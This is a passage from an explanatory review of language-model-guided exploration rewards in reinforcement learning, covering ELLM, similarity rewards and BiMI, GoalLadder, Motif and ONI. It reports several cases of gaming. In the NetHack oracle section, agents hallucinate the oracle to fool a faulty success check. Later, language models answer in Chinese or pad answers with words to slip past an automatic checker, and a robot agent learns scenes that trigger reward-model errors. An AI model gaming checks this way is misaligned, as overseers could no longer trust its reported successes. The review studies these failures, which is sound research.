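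When the goals didn't depend on the agent's situation, DLLM's score fell by about 7 points. It still scored higher than Dynalang, probably because GPT-4 had a general description of the game and could suggest things that would be useful at some point. Results with imperfect goals were similar in HomeGrid. When the language model had full information about the map, 67% of its goals were correct, yet agents did about as well as agents that always received correct goals.

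DLLM's agents receive both the task reward and the bonus for suggested goals throughout training, so the balance between them matters, as it did for the agent at the light switch. Doubling the weight of the bonus made the agents pursue suggested goals at the expense of the task reward.

DLLM did learn more from the same number of steps, but the comparisons leave out the experience used to train its captioner, the network that describes the agent's actions. The captioner learned from games played by other trained agents. In Minecraft, those games came from a 100-million-step run of DreamerV3, as long as DLLM's own training. In all three environments, the agents that played the games used the method that DLLM then beat by the reported margin.

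### Other tests and newer methods

Researchers proposing new methods have often run ELLM for comparison, which provides some independent evidence. In the DLLM experiments, ELLM earned a reward of 6.0 in Crafter after five million steps, close to the six achievements that Du and colleagues reported. It did poorly in HomeGrid and averaged only 0.3 milestones in Minecraft, where PPO reached 4.1 without any suggested goals. The DLLM paper suggests that ELLM could not interpret the task descriptions in HomeGrid and that Minecraft was too complex for it. These results do not isolate the effect of the goals, because ELLM used a simpler learning algorithm than DLLM, and researchers may spend less effort tuning a rival method than their own.

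Mantiuk and Grotehans, in a student re-implementation, replaced Codex with Mistral 7B, a small open model. Their documentation gives no results. When a language model proposes the goals, their program does not check whether the agent is facing the right object, so an agent could earn the bonus for "chop tree" by choosing that action in an empty field. They assume that the model will suggest only goals that suit the scene, but about one in seven of Codex's suggestions in Crafter did not.

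Newer methods try to prevent such suggestions by giving the language model more facts about the game. In *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025) have a language model read part of Crafter's code and the paper that introduced the game, then extract a graph showing which subgoals must come before others. A subgoal may require all of its listed conditions or only one. For example, making a wood sword requires both wood and a table, while fighting a zombie requires either a wood sword or a stone sword.

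During training, one language model proposes several plans, a second criticises and ranks them, and a third writes an improved plan if necessary. Fan and colleagues separate these roles because a model that checks its own plan tends to repeat its mistakes and be overconfident in the result. The agent earns extra reward for each subgoal it achieves in the current plan, and the program adjusts the graph according to the agent's progress. Fan and colleagues report that the method works on Crafter's 22 tasks. This success depends partly on information about the game that Codex never received, as is also true of the program that Qi and colleagues used to choose goals.

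*Causal-aware Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that builds such knowledge during training by keeping a graph of causes and effects in the game and refining it as the agent acts. Its agents unlocked more of the difficult achievements as training went on, though they learned slowly at first because the early graph was unreliable. Taking the graph from the game's code avoids this problem but requires access to the code.

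### How much depends on the simulator

ELLM's main results rely on captions and success checks from the simulator, and its performance in Crafter dropped when a learned captioner replaced some of these.

Du and colleagues are optimistic that off-the-shelf captioners will become usable for more tasks, but acknowledge that in some environments, training a captioner could take more work than recording demonstrations or writing a reward by hand. An exploration bonus based on captions would then be much less appealing, since it was meant to save people that work.

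The action space matters too. The original game has a single "do" action that attacks a zombie, eats a plant or chops a tree, depending on what the agent faces. Du and colleagues thought this gave agents too much human knowledge, so they replaced it with verb-and-noun pairs. These pairs are a reasonable way to test common sense, but they also create many of the useless actions that a language model can help an agent avoid. Once an agent stands in front of a tree, the goal "chop tree" also names the action it should choose.

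The advantage over novelty bonuses could therefore be smaller when fewer pointless actions are available. ELLM's small lead over PPO in Craftax-Classic, which follows Crafter's original rules, is consistent with this. But the agents in that test also received the task reward and got new goals less often, so the test does not isolate the effect of the action space.

The Housekeep results are the best evidence that ELLM does not need actions named after its goals, because the robot there learned to carry out suggestions through many small movements. The goals were still easy to put into words, though, and the simulator could detect when the robot had achieved them. Du and colleagues expect ELLM to help less where common sense is of little use or hard to express in language, as when a robot has to control fine movements of its fingers.

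## When similarity rewards the wrong behaviour

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested similarity rewards computed from game images, without a simulator to name the agent's actions. Their agents learned no better with these rewards than without them, and in two of three games they learned much less. Huang and colleagues blame false positive rewards, which an agent earns without achieving the goal, and argue that these do more harm than false negatives.

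### Instructions and images

The agents followed a list of instructions that people had prepared. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers wrote 97 instructions, and the first eight lead to the key by way of a ladder, a conveyor belt and a rope. In MiniGrid, the agent had to touch at least three objects in the right order across nine rooms. In Crafter, it received a fixed sequence of steps leading to a diamond.

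At each step, a program computed the cosine similarity between the agent's recent images and the current instruction, and added it to the task reward. Once the rewards for an instruction added up to 2.0, the program treated the instruction as completed and moved on to the next. It would therefore treat an instruction as completed after four steps at a similarity of 0.5, whatever the agent had done.

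Huang and colleagues tested two versions of this reward. Pixl2R compares the instruction with only the latest image, while ELLM- compares it with a short run of images. Both used CLIP, which the researchers trained further on recordings of skilled play paired with matching instructions. They had about 300 of these pairs for Montezuma's Revenge and 80,000 for MiniGrid and Crafter.

ELLM- leaves out the language model that proposes goals in ELLM, and its score compares images with text instead of comparing two short texts. The experiments therefore test how well a learned similarity score works as a reward, and provide little evidence about the value of a language model's suggestions.

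### Shared words and missing steps

Huang and colleagues describe two faults of cosine similarity. The first, which they call state entanglement, is that two texts can share most of their words and still describe different outcomes. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word, so their embeddings may lie close together, although the acts have very different results. An agent could then earn most of the reward for one by doing the other, as with chopping trees and chopping grass in Du and colleagues' captioner test.

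The other fault, composition insensitivity, affects instructions with several parts. "Tidy the room before leaving" requires two acts in order. An agent that leaves without tidying, or leaves and then comes back to tidy, may still produce images that resemble the instruction. Moving through the list one instruction at a time doesn't solve this, because a single instruction can contain several steps.

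The researchers looked for these faults by taking recordings with matching instructions and altering either the recording or the instruction. The examples in the table are invented.

| Change | Example | What a good score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the images | Climbing down a ladder becomes climbing up | Fall |
| Negate the instruction | "Do not jump over the skull" | Fall |
| Reword the instruction | "Leap across the skull" | Stay high |
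| Join two pairs and swap the order in one half | The text puts the ladder first, the images put the key first | Fall |
| Join two pairs and cut the images | The text asks for the ladder and the key, the images show only the ladder | Fall |
| Join two pairs and cut the text | The text asks for the ladder, the images show the ladder and the key | Debatable |

In all three games, the networks gave high scores to altered pairs, even though Huang and colleagues had trained them on similar pairs as examples of what not to match. Some of these high scores are correct, since a reworded instruction should still match, and an agent that climbs the ladder and takes the key has still followed an instruction to climb the ladder. The clearest errors are the high scores for negated instructions and for recordings with a step missing.

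Some errors also come from the network's input. Pixl2R's single image can't show whether the player is going up or down a ladder, and Luo, Zhang and colleagues point out in *MVR* that a single camera angle can hide part of the scene.

### Paid for falling off cliffs

Huang and colleagues mapped where agents earned similarity rewards in Montezuma's Revenge. The task was to take the key and leave the room, but agents earned rewards across large parts of the room, including for falling off cliffs. They also tended to repeat the easiest rewarded movements, such as walking in one direction, instead of attempting the precisely timed jumps the instructions required.

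In MiniGrid and Crafter, where the view moves with the player, Huang and colleagues measured how many steps separated each reward from the moment the agent reached the goal. Many rewards were false positives that came before the agent reached the goal. MiniGrid also produced many false negatives, which they attribute to its abstract shapes looking nothing like the photographs CLIP learned from.

The networks had seemed accurate before the agents began training. Huang and colleagues report that 98% of the matches ELLM- accepted on held-out recordings from Crafter were correct. That figure may be wrong, because they also report a recall of 97% and an F1 score of 0.85, and F1, which combines the two, should then be about 0.98. Even if the 98% is correct, it describes only recordings of skilled play. A beginner produces many scenes that experts never do, such as a fall from a ledge, and training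 makes the agent repeat whichever of them earns a reward.

The next table compares the similarity rewards with plain PPO and with DEIR, a 2023 novelty bonus that Huang and colleagues group with RND as a reward for surprise. All the agents learned with PPO.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
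| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Adding Pixl2R to DEIR reduced the MiniGrid score from 55.5 to 17.3, below the score of plain PPO. A poor similarity reward can therefore undo the benefit of a good novelty bonus.

The scores in Montezuma's Revenge are too low to support much of a ranking. Each score combines the success rates s₁, …, s_N for the N instructions:

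score = exp((1/N) Σ ln(1 + s_k)) − 1

If the success rates are percentages, as in Crafter's own scoring, and N is 97, an agent that always completes three instructions and never completes any others scores 0.15. None of these agents got far in their 8 million frames of training. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that mastering the game takes about a billion. The published settings for this game list RND instead of DEIR, so it is unclear which novelty bonus produced the second row.

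In Crafter, part of the loss came from the instructions themselves. A fixed list of steps for getting a diamond does not cover what to do when a zombie attacks. Huang and colleagues found that following the list hindered the agents. Crafter is therefore weaker evidence against similarity scores than MiniGrid, where the order of the instructions was part of the task.

### Misplaced rewards in a controlled test

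A learned network produces both false negatives and false positives, so the researchers built artificial rewards that produced only one or the other. These rewards used the game's internal data to detect when an agent had reached the place that an instruction described. To simulate false negatives, the researchers removed x% of the rewards for instructions. To simulate false positives, they kept every correct reward and added a one-time reward of 0.1 at places covering x% of the map. The agents with false positives did worse than those with false negatives.

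However, x does not measure the same amount of error in the two versions. Suppose a map has 1,000 places and an agent must carry out ten instructions, each with a correct reward of 1. With x at 10, the false negative version removes one reward, worth 1 in total. The false positive version adds 100 rewards of 0.1, worth 10 in total, as much as all the correct rewards together. The experiment shows that small misplaced rewards can do harm, but it can't show that one false positive is worse than one false negative.

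Another test used the first part of Montezuma's Revenge, with RND as the novelty bonus and three kinds of instruction reward. The perfect version rewarded each instruction only in the right place and order. The "near miss" version also gave a small reward for coming within a certain distance of the right place. The "any order" version gave the correct rewards but let the agent collect them in any order. The learning score in the table is the area under the learning curve, which is larger when agents reach the goal sooner.

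| Rewards added to PPO | Learning score | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | All runs failed | 0% |
| Perfect instructions | 0.287 | 100% |
| RND | 0.550 | 100% |
| RND and perfect instructions | 0.608 | 100% |
| RND and near misses | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| RND and any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

With near-miss rewards, agents spent more time at dead ends and fell off cliffs more often, since a fall could take them close enough to a rewarded place to earn the reward. When the order didn't matter, they kept pursuing the reward for the final instruction, which was to walk left to the door, even though they had not collected the key it needs. Carrying out every instruction would still have earned the most reward overall, but the agents settled for the nearby door, and RND's bonus did not draw them away from it within the time allowed.

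Huang and colleagues treat the agents with RND alone as a case where every instruction reward is a false negative. Those agents reached the goal in every run, while agents with false positives often failed, so by this comparison false positives were worse. But withholding every instruction reward was harmless only because RND gave the agents another reason to explore. Without RND, agents with no added reward never reached the goal, while agents with perfect instructions always did.

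The perfect instructions also added little to RND. The rise from 0.550 to 0.608 is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.07 for each. A false negative can hurt an agent only as much as the missing reward would have helped it, which here was not much. The agents with RND had found a shorter route, jumping straight to the rope and skipping the ladder and conveyor belt in the instructions.

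### Why overestimated progress might be worse

Huang and colleagues begin their mathematical argument by explaining how correct rewards help. Until an agent finds a reward, they model its learning as a random walk through the possible settings of its network. A random walk needs about D² steps to cover a distance D, so reaching the right settings from 12 units away takes about 144 steps. If correct rewards split that distance into four stretches of 3 units each, it takes about 4 × 9 = 36 steps.

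One analysis of incorrect rewards treats a similarity reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to success. Let V*(s) be the highest return an agent can expect from state s, and let h(s) be the reward's estimate of it. A false positive makes h(s) too high, because the agent appears to have finished a step that it must still go back and do, and a false negative makes h(s) too low.

They then apply results from heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, or HuRL, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2021. HuRL adds the estimate to the task reward and gives later rewards less weight:

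r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and γ̃ = λγ

Here s′ is the next state and λ is a number between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, the estimate drops out and the agent faces the original task. The performance gap is the difference between the best possible return from the starting state and the return of the agent's policy. It has two parts, regret and bias. Regret measures how far the agent is from the best policy for the altered rewards. Bias measures how far the altered rewards lead it away from the original task, and it has an upper bound:

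bias ≤ (1 − λ)γ(B₁ + B₂)

B₁ adds up V* − h along the best policy's path, giving later steps less weight, so it grows when the estimate h is too low. B₂ adds up h − Ṽ* along the agent's own path, where Ṽ* is the best return under the altered rewards, so it grows when h is too high. If h is "pessimistic", B₂ is at most 0 and only B₁ remains. If h is too high in some states, B₂ has no simple limit, because the agent may head for those states and find more overestimates on the way.

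An estimate is pessimistic, in the technical sense that the proof requires, if in every state

max over actions of [r + γh(s′)] ≥ h(s)

In the corridor with the lamp, a false positive can break this condition. With γ = 0.9, the true values of squares 0, 1 and 2 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Suppose h is correct for squares 1 and 2 but is 0.95 for square 0. The best move from square 0 is to the right, which gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is less than 0.95, so the condition fails.

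False negatives can violate the pessimism condition, which requires more than that h is never too high. Suppose h is correct everywhere except on square 1, where a false negative reduces it to 0. From square 0, moving right now gives 0.9 × 0 = 0. Moving left leaves the agent in place and gives 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. Both are below h(0), which is 0.81, so the condition fails. Huang and colleagues say that false negatives preserve pessimism because they never make h too high, but the guarantee doesn't cover every pattern of false negatives. It does hold if h is 0 everywhere.

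Even where the guarantee holds, it is only an upper bound. False positives have no such bound, so the harm they do in a given task could be large or small. An estimate that is too low also has a drawback, because it increases B₁.

The argument also assumes that the instructions describe landmarks that every successful route must pass. The shortcut to the rope contradicts this, since agents reached the goal without the ladder or the conveyor belt. If an agent can safely skip a step, a false positive for that step would not force it to go back. The mathematics gives a plausible reason why false positives could build on one another, but the evidence that they did comes from the experiments.

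Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their long tasks with very sparse rewards may exaggerate the effect of false positives. They accept that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help an agent explore, as long as the reward does not overstate how much of the task the agent has done.

### A stricter reward

Their remedy, BiMI (binary mutual information), sets the threshold from examples, gives a reward only once for each instruction, and reduces the reward for instructions that the network seems to recognise too often.

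To set the threshold q, the researchers measured the similarity between recordings and instructions known to match. They wanted at least 90% of correct matches to pass. For example, if the lowest of ten correct matches scored 0.62 and the next lowest 0.74, a threshold of 0.74 would let nine through. Anyone reproducing the method should check this step, because the published pseudocode, taken literally, picks one of the highest scores, which would reject most correct matches. In the reported tests, at least 94% of correct matches passed, which fits the written description.

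The reduction is based on mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If the network recognises "climb the ladder" whatever the agent does, its verdict reveals nothing about the agent's behaviour. BiMI therefore records f, the share of steps at which the instruction passed the threshold while the agent was using the previous version of its policy. The reward is

r_bonus = max(b − f, 0)

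where b is 1 if the similarity is at least q, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose q is 0.74 and an agent falls past a ladder, and each step of the fall has a similarity of 0.60 to "climb down the ladder". The original method gives a reward of 0.60 at every step, so the total passes the cap of 2.0 at the fourth step and the agent moves on to the next instruction. BiMI gives no reward, because 0.60 is below q. If the similarity were 0.80 instead, and the instruction had passed the threshold at 300 of the last 1,000 steps, f would be 0.3 and BiMI would give a single reward of 0.7. If the instruction had passed at only 10 of those steps, the reward would be 0.99.

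BiMI reduces the reward for a false positive but doesn't always remove it. A false positive that passes the threshold also ends the instruction, so the agent gets no reward if it then climbs the ladder properly.

The next table gives the results, including those for a simpler version with the threshold and the one-time reward but no reduction for frequency.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
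|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R, simpler version | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, simpler version | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| ELLM- with BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

In MiniGrid, BiMI raised the score of Pixl2R from 12.4 to 37.5 and the score of ELLM- from 19.4 to 33.6. On its own, it made little difference in Montezuma's Revenge, where fewer rewards also meant less guidance. Adding DEIR raised the scores to 0.267 and 0.279, equivalent to consistently completing about five instructions instead of three. The remaining rewards were concentrated at the important places, and agents earned very little for falling off cliffs and picked up the first key more often.

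In Crafter, BiMI lowered both scores unless the agents also had DEIR. An agent must eat and drink repeatedly to survive, so the network detects these acts often and BiMI cuts the reward for them. The simpler version, which does not account for frequency, improved both scores slightly.

Huang and colleagues compare BiMI mainly with the original similarity rewards, and it improves on them by a large margin. The novelty bonus DEIR is harder to beat, even on its own. In MiniGrid, DEIR alone scored 55.5, and adding instructions and BiMI brought almost no further improvement. BiMI mostly stopped the similarity reward from doing harm there. In Crafter, DEIR alone scored 19.7, well above the 13.1 of the best combination. The combination clearly beat DEIR alone only in Montezuma's Revenge.

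### The same errors in newer models

CLIP dates from 2021, and newer vision-language models can describe a scene and answer questions about it. They still score some failures too high and some successes too low. *RoboReward* (2026) examines Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built partly to judge a robot's progress. In one recording, the robot held a toy monkey above a towel without having clearly put it down, and the model gave the attempt the full score of 5. In another, the robot opened a drawer, but the model gave the attempt only 2.

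Training on such scores can produce the behaviour that Huang and colleagues saw in Montezuma's Revenge. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent was trained on a simulated nut-fitting task using only a vision-language model's rewards. The rewards rose steadily during training, but the agent never completed the task. The model had often judged the nut to be in place before it was, and the agent learned to produce the scenes that caused this error.

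A stricter threshold also helps in *VLAW* (2026), where a reward model uses 16 frames of a robot's attempt to predict whether it succeeded. The model's yes-or-no outputs classified too many failures as successes, so the researchers counted an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts. As with BiMI, the stricter rule risks rejecting some real successes.

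### How much false negatives cost

Experiments on training language models with automatic checkers suggest that false negatives can delay learning and also teach unwanted behaviour. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first almost every correct answer was a false negative. The two models still learned, but later than usual, because they first had to find a way past the checker. Qwen began to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repeated English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

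These models could recover because some correct answers still earned a reward. When a checker rejects every answer in one subject, the model has no reward to learn from and makes no progress in that subject.

Fewer false negatives can also improve the final result. *TinyV* (2025) reports that a checker designed to recognise more correct answers to mathematics problems led to faster learning and better final performance. Setting the threshold as high as possible is therefore a poor general rule. A false negative does little harm if the agent can earn the reward in another way or has a novelty bonus to keep it exploring, but it does a lot of harm if it prevents the agent from learning a skill it can't learn any other way.

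### Other ways to handle a noisy score

FuRL, a 2024 method by Fu and colleagues, is designed to work despite errors in the score. According to Huang and colleagues, it keeps training the vision-language model while the agent learns, and trains a separate exploration policy to get the agent out of places where misleading rewards have trapped it. Huang and colleagues think continuing to train a large model this way takes too many resources. They did not test FuRL against BiMI, but they expect BiMI to work well with methods that improve exploration.

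Another approach is to compare two situations instead of scoring one. *VLM-AR3L* reports that comparisons guide agents more reliably in long or visually ambiguous tasks, while absolute scores tend to work well when there is a clear measure of overall progress.

Zakharov and Whiteson (2025), in *GoalLadder*, use comparisons to find a picture of the goal. The method repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays an episode, and the program picks a few images from it at random.
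2. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compares each image with the best goal found so far. An image that appears closer to completing the task joins a list of up to ten candidates.
3. The model compares pairs of candidates, and the program updates their ratings.
4. The agent trains to reach a state that looks like the top-rated candidate.

The ratings work like those of chess players. If candidates i and j have ratings e_i and e_j, the expected result for i is

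E_i = 1 / (1 + 10^((e_j − e_i)/C))

where C sets how much a difference in ratings matters. Two candidates with equal ratings each have an expected result of 0.5. A candidate that is C points behind has an expected result of 1/11, or about 0.09. After each comparison, a rating moves by a fixed fraction of the difference between the actual and expected results. One mistaken verdict can put a poor image on the list, but the image will lose later comparisons and drop down again, provided the model is right more often than not.

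The agent's reward is the negative distance between the embeddings of its current image and the top candidate. A separate network, trained on images from the task, computes these embeddings, so the reward never compares an image with text. The program chooses a new target only every 5,000 steps, which keeps brief rating errors from disrupting training.

Zakharov and Whiteson tested GoalLadder on two classic control problems and five robot tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Agents trained with it succeeded about 95% of the time on average, compared with about 45% for the best alternative. The alternatives included rewards based on CLIP similarity, RoboCLIP, and a method that trains a reward function on a vision-language model's comparisons. GoalLadder agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true task reward.

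These tasks were much shorter than those Huang and colleagues used, and a single picture could show when each was complete. Repeated comparisons correct the model's occasional mistakes, but not those it makes every time. A picture of the player at the door in Montezuma's Revenge would also look like success to a model that overlooked the missing key.

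## Rewards from a model's judgement of events

A similarity reward depends on how closely an agent's act matches the wording or picture of a goal. The main alternative is to ask a model which of two events is better. In NetHack, for example, a language model can judge that opening a door is more promising than walking into a wall, even if nobody has set a goal about doors. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) collected many such judgements and trained a network to turn them into an exploration bonus. They reasoned that judging an outcome is often easier than working out how to reach it. Their language model never chooses an action and does not need to know which actions the game allows.

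### From comparisons to a bonus

The Motif method needs events to compare. NetHack prints a text message on about 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", and Motif uses these messages as captions. The researchers took them from games played by an existing agent, sampled every 100 million steps as it trained on the game score for a billion steps. They kept about ten million observations, without the actions or rewards, and drew 500,000 pairs from them.

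The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, then compared the two messages in each pair. The researchers asked it to recall what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages and choose the better one, or neither. The standard prompt also included a hint to prefer players who raise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. The model gave a usable answer for about 90% of the pairs, and the researchers discarded the rest.

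In one pair, the messages were "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." and "It's solid stone." Llama 2 chose the first because the stairs might lead deeper into the dungeon and the helmet might help in a fight. The choice was sensible, but part of the reasoning was wrong because those stairs lead up.

The researchers next trained a small network to give each message m a score r(m) that agrees with these choices. The network's scores for messages a and b imply a probability that a is the better one:

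P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability the network gives to Llama 2's choice. If "The door opens." has a score of 2 and "It's solid stone." has a score of 0, the door message has a probability of 0.88 of being the better one. If Llama 2 chose the door message, the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. If it chose the stone message, the loss is about 2.13, and training moves the two scores closer together. If it chose neither, the loss is the average of the two, 1.13, and would be lowest if the scores were equal. The scores have to fit thousands of comparisons, so a single odd answer has little effect.

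The network reads the message character by character and can also score messages that were not in any pair. It replaces Llama 2 from this point on, so training the agent requires no further queries. The program standardises the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then computes the bonus:

r_bonus = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

Here N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, and the threshold ε is the median score. The reward for a message is its full score the first time, an eighth of that the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time. All later repeats together add at most about 20% to the first reward. This is similar to ELLM's once-per-episode filter, but slightly more lenient.

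Dividing by the count was essential because agents otherwise got stuck in endless loops. The bonus encouraged agents to use armour and weapons, as good players do, but the score task had no actions for using them.

The threshold removes noise from the lower half of the scores, but it also discards useful information. Messages about kicking a kitten or attacking a peaceful character had some of the lowest scores. The threshold sets their reward to 0, the same as for any dull message, so the bonus never penalises the agent for such acts.

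### A better score without training on it

Agents trained on Motif's bonus alone reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. RND, the novelty bonus based on a random network, helped little on this task. Klissarov and colleagues also tried giving every message a reward of 1. That version was not competitive either, which suggests that Motif's advantage came from Llama 2's judgements and not just from the use of messages.

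The bonus carried some information about the score, because the messages came from agents trained on the score and the prompt named three ways of raising it. When the researchers removed this hint from the prompt, agents still performed well, but significantly worse than with it. Excluding all messages from episodes with more than 700 points reduced performance only slightly. Performance collapsed when they lowered the limit to 400 points, which left only a few tens of thousands of pairs.

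The agents' behaviour helps to explain the result. An agent trained on the score hurries downstairs, because new levels and the gold on them earn points immediately, and it soon meets monsters it is too weak to fight. An agent trained on the bonus kills more monsters, gains more experience and lives longer. An agent trained on both rewards uses its combat skills to go deeper and collect more gold, but it dies sooner than one trained on the bonus alone.

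The bonus also rewards acts that are likely to lead to further progress. The highest-scoring messages included "The door opens." and messages about finding a hidden door and pushing a boulder aside. Motif rewards the agent as soon as the door opens, whereas a novelty bonus would reward it only when it reached the room behind the door, and training would then have to credit that reward to opening the door. Klissarov and colleagues therefore compare the bonus to a value function, which estimates the return an agent can expect from a state.

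This helped in tasks with rare rewards. In three of them, the agent earned a task reward only for reaching the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon. Motif's agents learned to reach the second level sooner than the others, though RND's agents eventually did better. On the tasks for the third and fourth levels, Motif's agents made significant progress, while agents with only the task reward, or with RND added to it, never succeeded. Motif's agents also reached the third level more often when a larger Llama 2 model made the comparisons.

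Each NetHack player starts with a pet. Killing it earns the agent points and stops it from killing monsters that the agent could have killed for points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on Motif's bonus, though the second figure varied widely between runs. Klissarov and colleagues see this as a sign that the bonus reflects human intuition. But the bonus doesn't penalise attacking a pet, so the difference may come mostly from removing the score's incentive to kill it.

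Some of the judgements were poor. Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages, and "It's a wall." was among the highest-scoring ones.

### Steering an agent with a sentence

The researchers could change what an agent did by changing the hint in the prompt. They wrote three new hints, had Llama 2 compare the same 500,000 pairs for each one, and trained agents on the resulting bonuses. The table compares these agents with agents trained on bonuses from a prompt without a hint.

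| What the prompt favoured | Measure | Improvement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting gold | Gold collected | 106% | 64% to 157% |
| Going down the dungeon | Dungeon level reached | 17% | 9% to 26% |
| Fighting | Monsters killed | 150% | 140% to 161% |

A short instruction therefore more than doubled the gold collected or the monsters killed, but it had a much smaller effect on how far agents descended.

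The instructions also had side effects. The fighting prompt told Llama 2 to prefer combat and made no exception for pets. "Really attack the little dog?" was one of the messages that rose most in rank, although messages about attacking pets had ranked near the bottom under the standard prompt. The gold prompt raised the rank of messages about picking up gold, but also of "You hear someone counting money", although hearing this gives the player no gold. It also favoured trying doors, presumably because there might be gold behind them.

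### The imaginary oracle

In NetHack's oracle task, the agent earns a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down in one branch of the dungeon. Nobody had reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. With Motif's bonus added to the task reward, agents succeeded about 30% of the time. But Klissarov and colleagues found that these agents almost never went past the first level.

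The agents had learned the following routine:

1. The agent stays alive for thousands of steps until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse.
3. It starts to hallucinate, which makes monsters appear on the screen as other characters from the game.
4. It finds another monster and avoids attacking it, even if the monster attacks first.
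5. If the agent survives and is still hallucinating, the monster's appearance keeps changing. It may look like a yeti for a while, and eventually it looks like the oracle.

The success check only tests whether a character near the agent appears to be the oracle, so it marks the task complete and the agent receives the 50 points.

This is an elaborate case of reward hacking. NetHack has hundreds of kinds of monster and generates a new dungeon for each game, so the agent can't memorise a route to a yellow mold. Agents trained on the task reward alone did not discover the trick.

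Klissarov and colleagues call the general phenomenon "misalignment by composition". They define it as misaligned behaviour that emerges when an agent optimises a combination of rewards, each of which leads to aligned behaviour when optimised alone. They think it may also occur elsewhere, such as in chat agents, and suggest further research.

### Was the combination to blame?

The oracle case does not clearly fit this definition, because the task reward itself was faulty. The success check gave 50 points for either a hallucinated oracle or the real one. An agent that optimised this reward perfectly would have no reason to prefer the real oracle, and with discounting it would choose whichever it could reach sooner. Agents trained on the task reward alone did not cheat, but they also made no meaningful progress, so their results don't show that an agent that succeeded in optimising this reward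 would behave well.

In a true case of misalignment by composition, each reward alone favours a harmless policy, but their sum favours a harmful one. Suppose an agent can choose among three policies. An honest way of doing the task earns 10 from the task reward and nothing from the bonus. Harmless exploration earns nothing from the task reward and 10 from the bonus. An exploit earns 7 from each, so it has the highest total, 14 against 10 for each of the others. The exploit falls short of the maximum on both rewards, whereas in NetHack the false oracle earned the full task reward.

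In the oracle task, the bonus seems to have given agents the skills they needed for the exploit. They learned to survive and kill monsters, and messages offering the player a corpse to eat were among the highest-scoring. Without these skills, an agent was unlikely to meet, defeat and eat a yellow mold often enough to learn what followed. The version of Go-Explore that learned to sacrifice lives in Montezuma's Revenge shows the same pattern.

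Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt, keeping almost the same meaning. They called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement. The task reward and its faulty check stayed the same, but agents trained with the resulting bonus learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. This is the strongest evidence that whether an agent exploits the flaw depends on the bonus as well as the task reward.

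A designer could hardly have predicted this from the two prompts, since neither mentions hallucination or the oracle. A small change in wording altered some of Llama 2's choices, which changed the bonus and so led the agent to a different solution. On the score task, the two prompts made no significant difference. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that small changes in the bonus matter less when many kinds of behaviour can achieve the task.

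The researchers also corrected the check so that an agent succeeded only if it stood by the oracle while not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards could still do this version of the task, although less often than the original. Agents trained on the bonus alone did only slightly better than agents using other methods. The same bonus could therefore help agents find the real oracle once the false one no longer counted, and correcting the check could remove this exploit without changing the bonus.

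Before the correction, the same faulty check determined both the reward and the success rate. An evaluation that reported only the 30% would have shown progress on one of NetHack's hardest tasks.

### Judging events during training

Motif needs a varied set of recorded games before training begins. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a set may not exist, and that producing one may already require a good reward. The paper's method, ONI, has a language model judge the agent's own experience while the agent is learning.

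The language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, runs on a separate machine. The agent does not wait for the model's labels, so training keeps 80% to 95% of its usual speed. The model labels about 810,000 messages during a run of two billion steps, which takes 19 to 20 hours. This is about 0.04% of the agent's observations, but most NetHack screens have no message and many messages recur, so one label can apply to many observations.

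Zheng and colleagues built three versions of ONI:

- The retrieval version asks whether a message is helpful for the task, stores the answer in a table, and gives a reward of 1 or 0 whenever exactly the same message appears. A message that is not yet in the table earns nothing.
- The classification version trains a network on these yes-or-no labels, so it can also reward new messages that resemble earlier ones. It gives the same reward for finding a few gold pieces as for finding hundreds.
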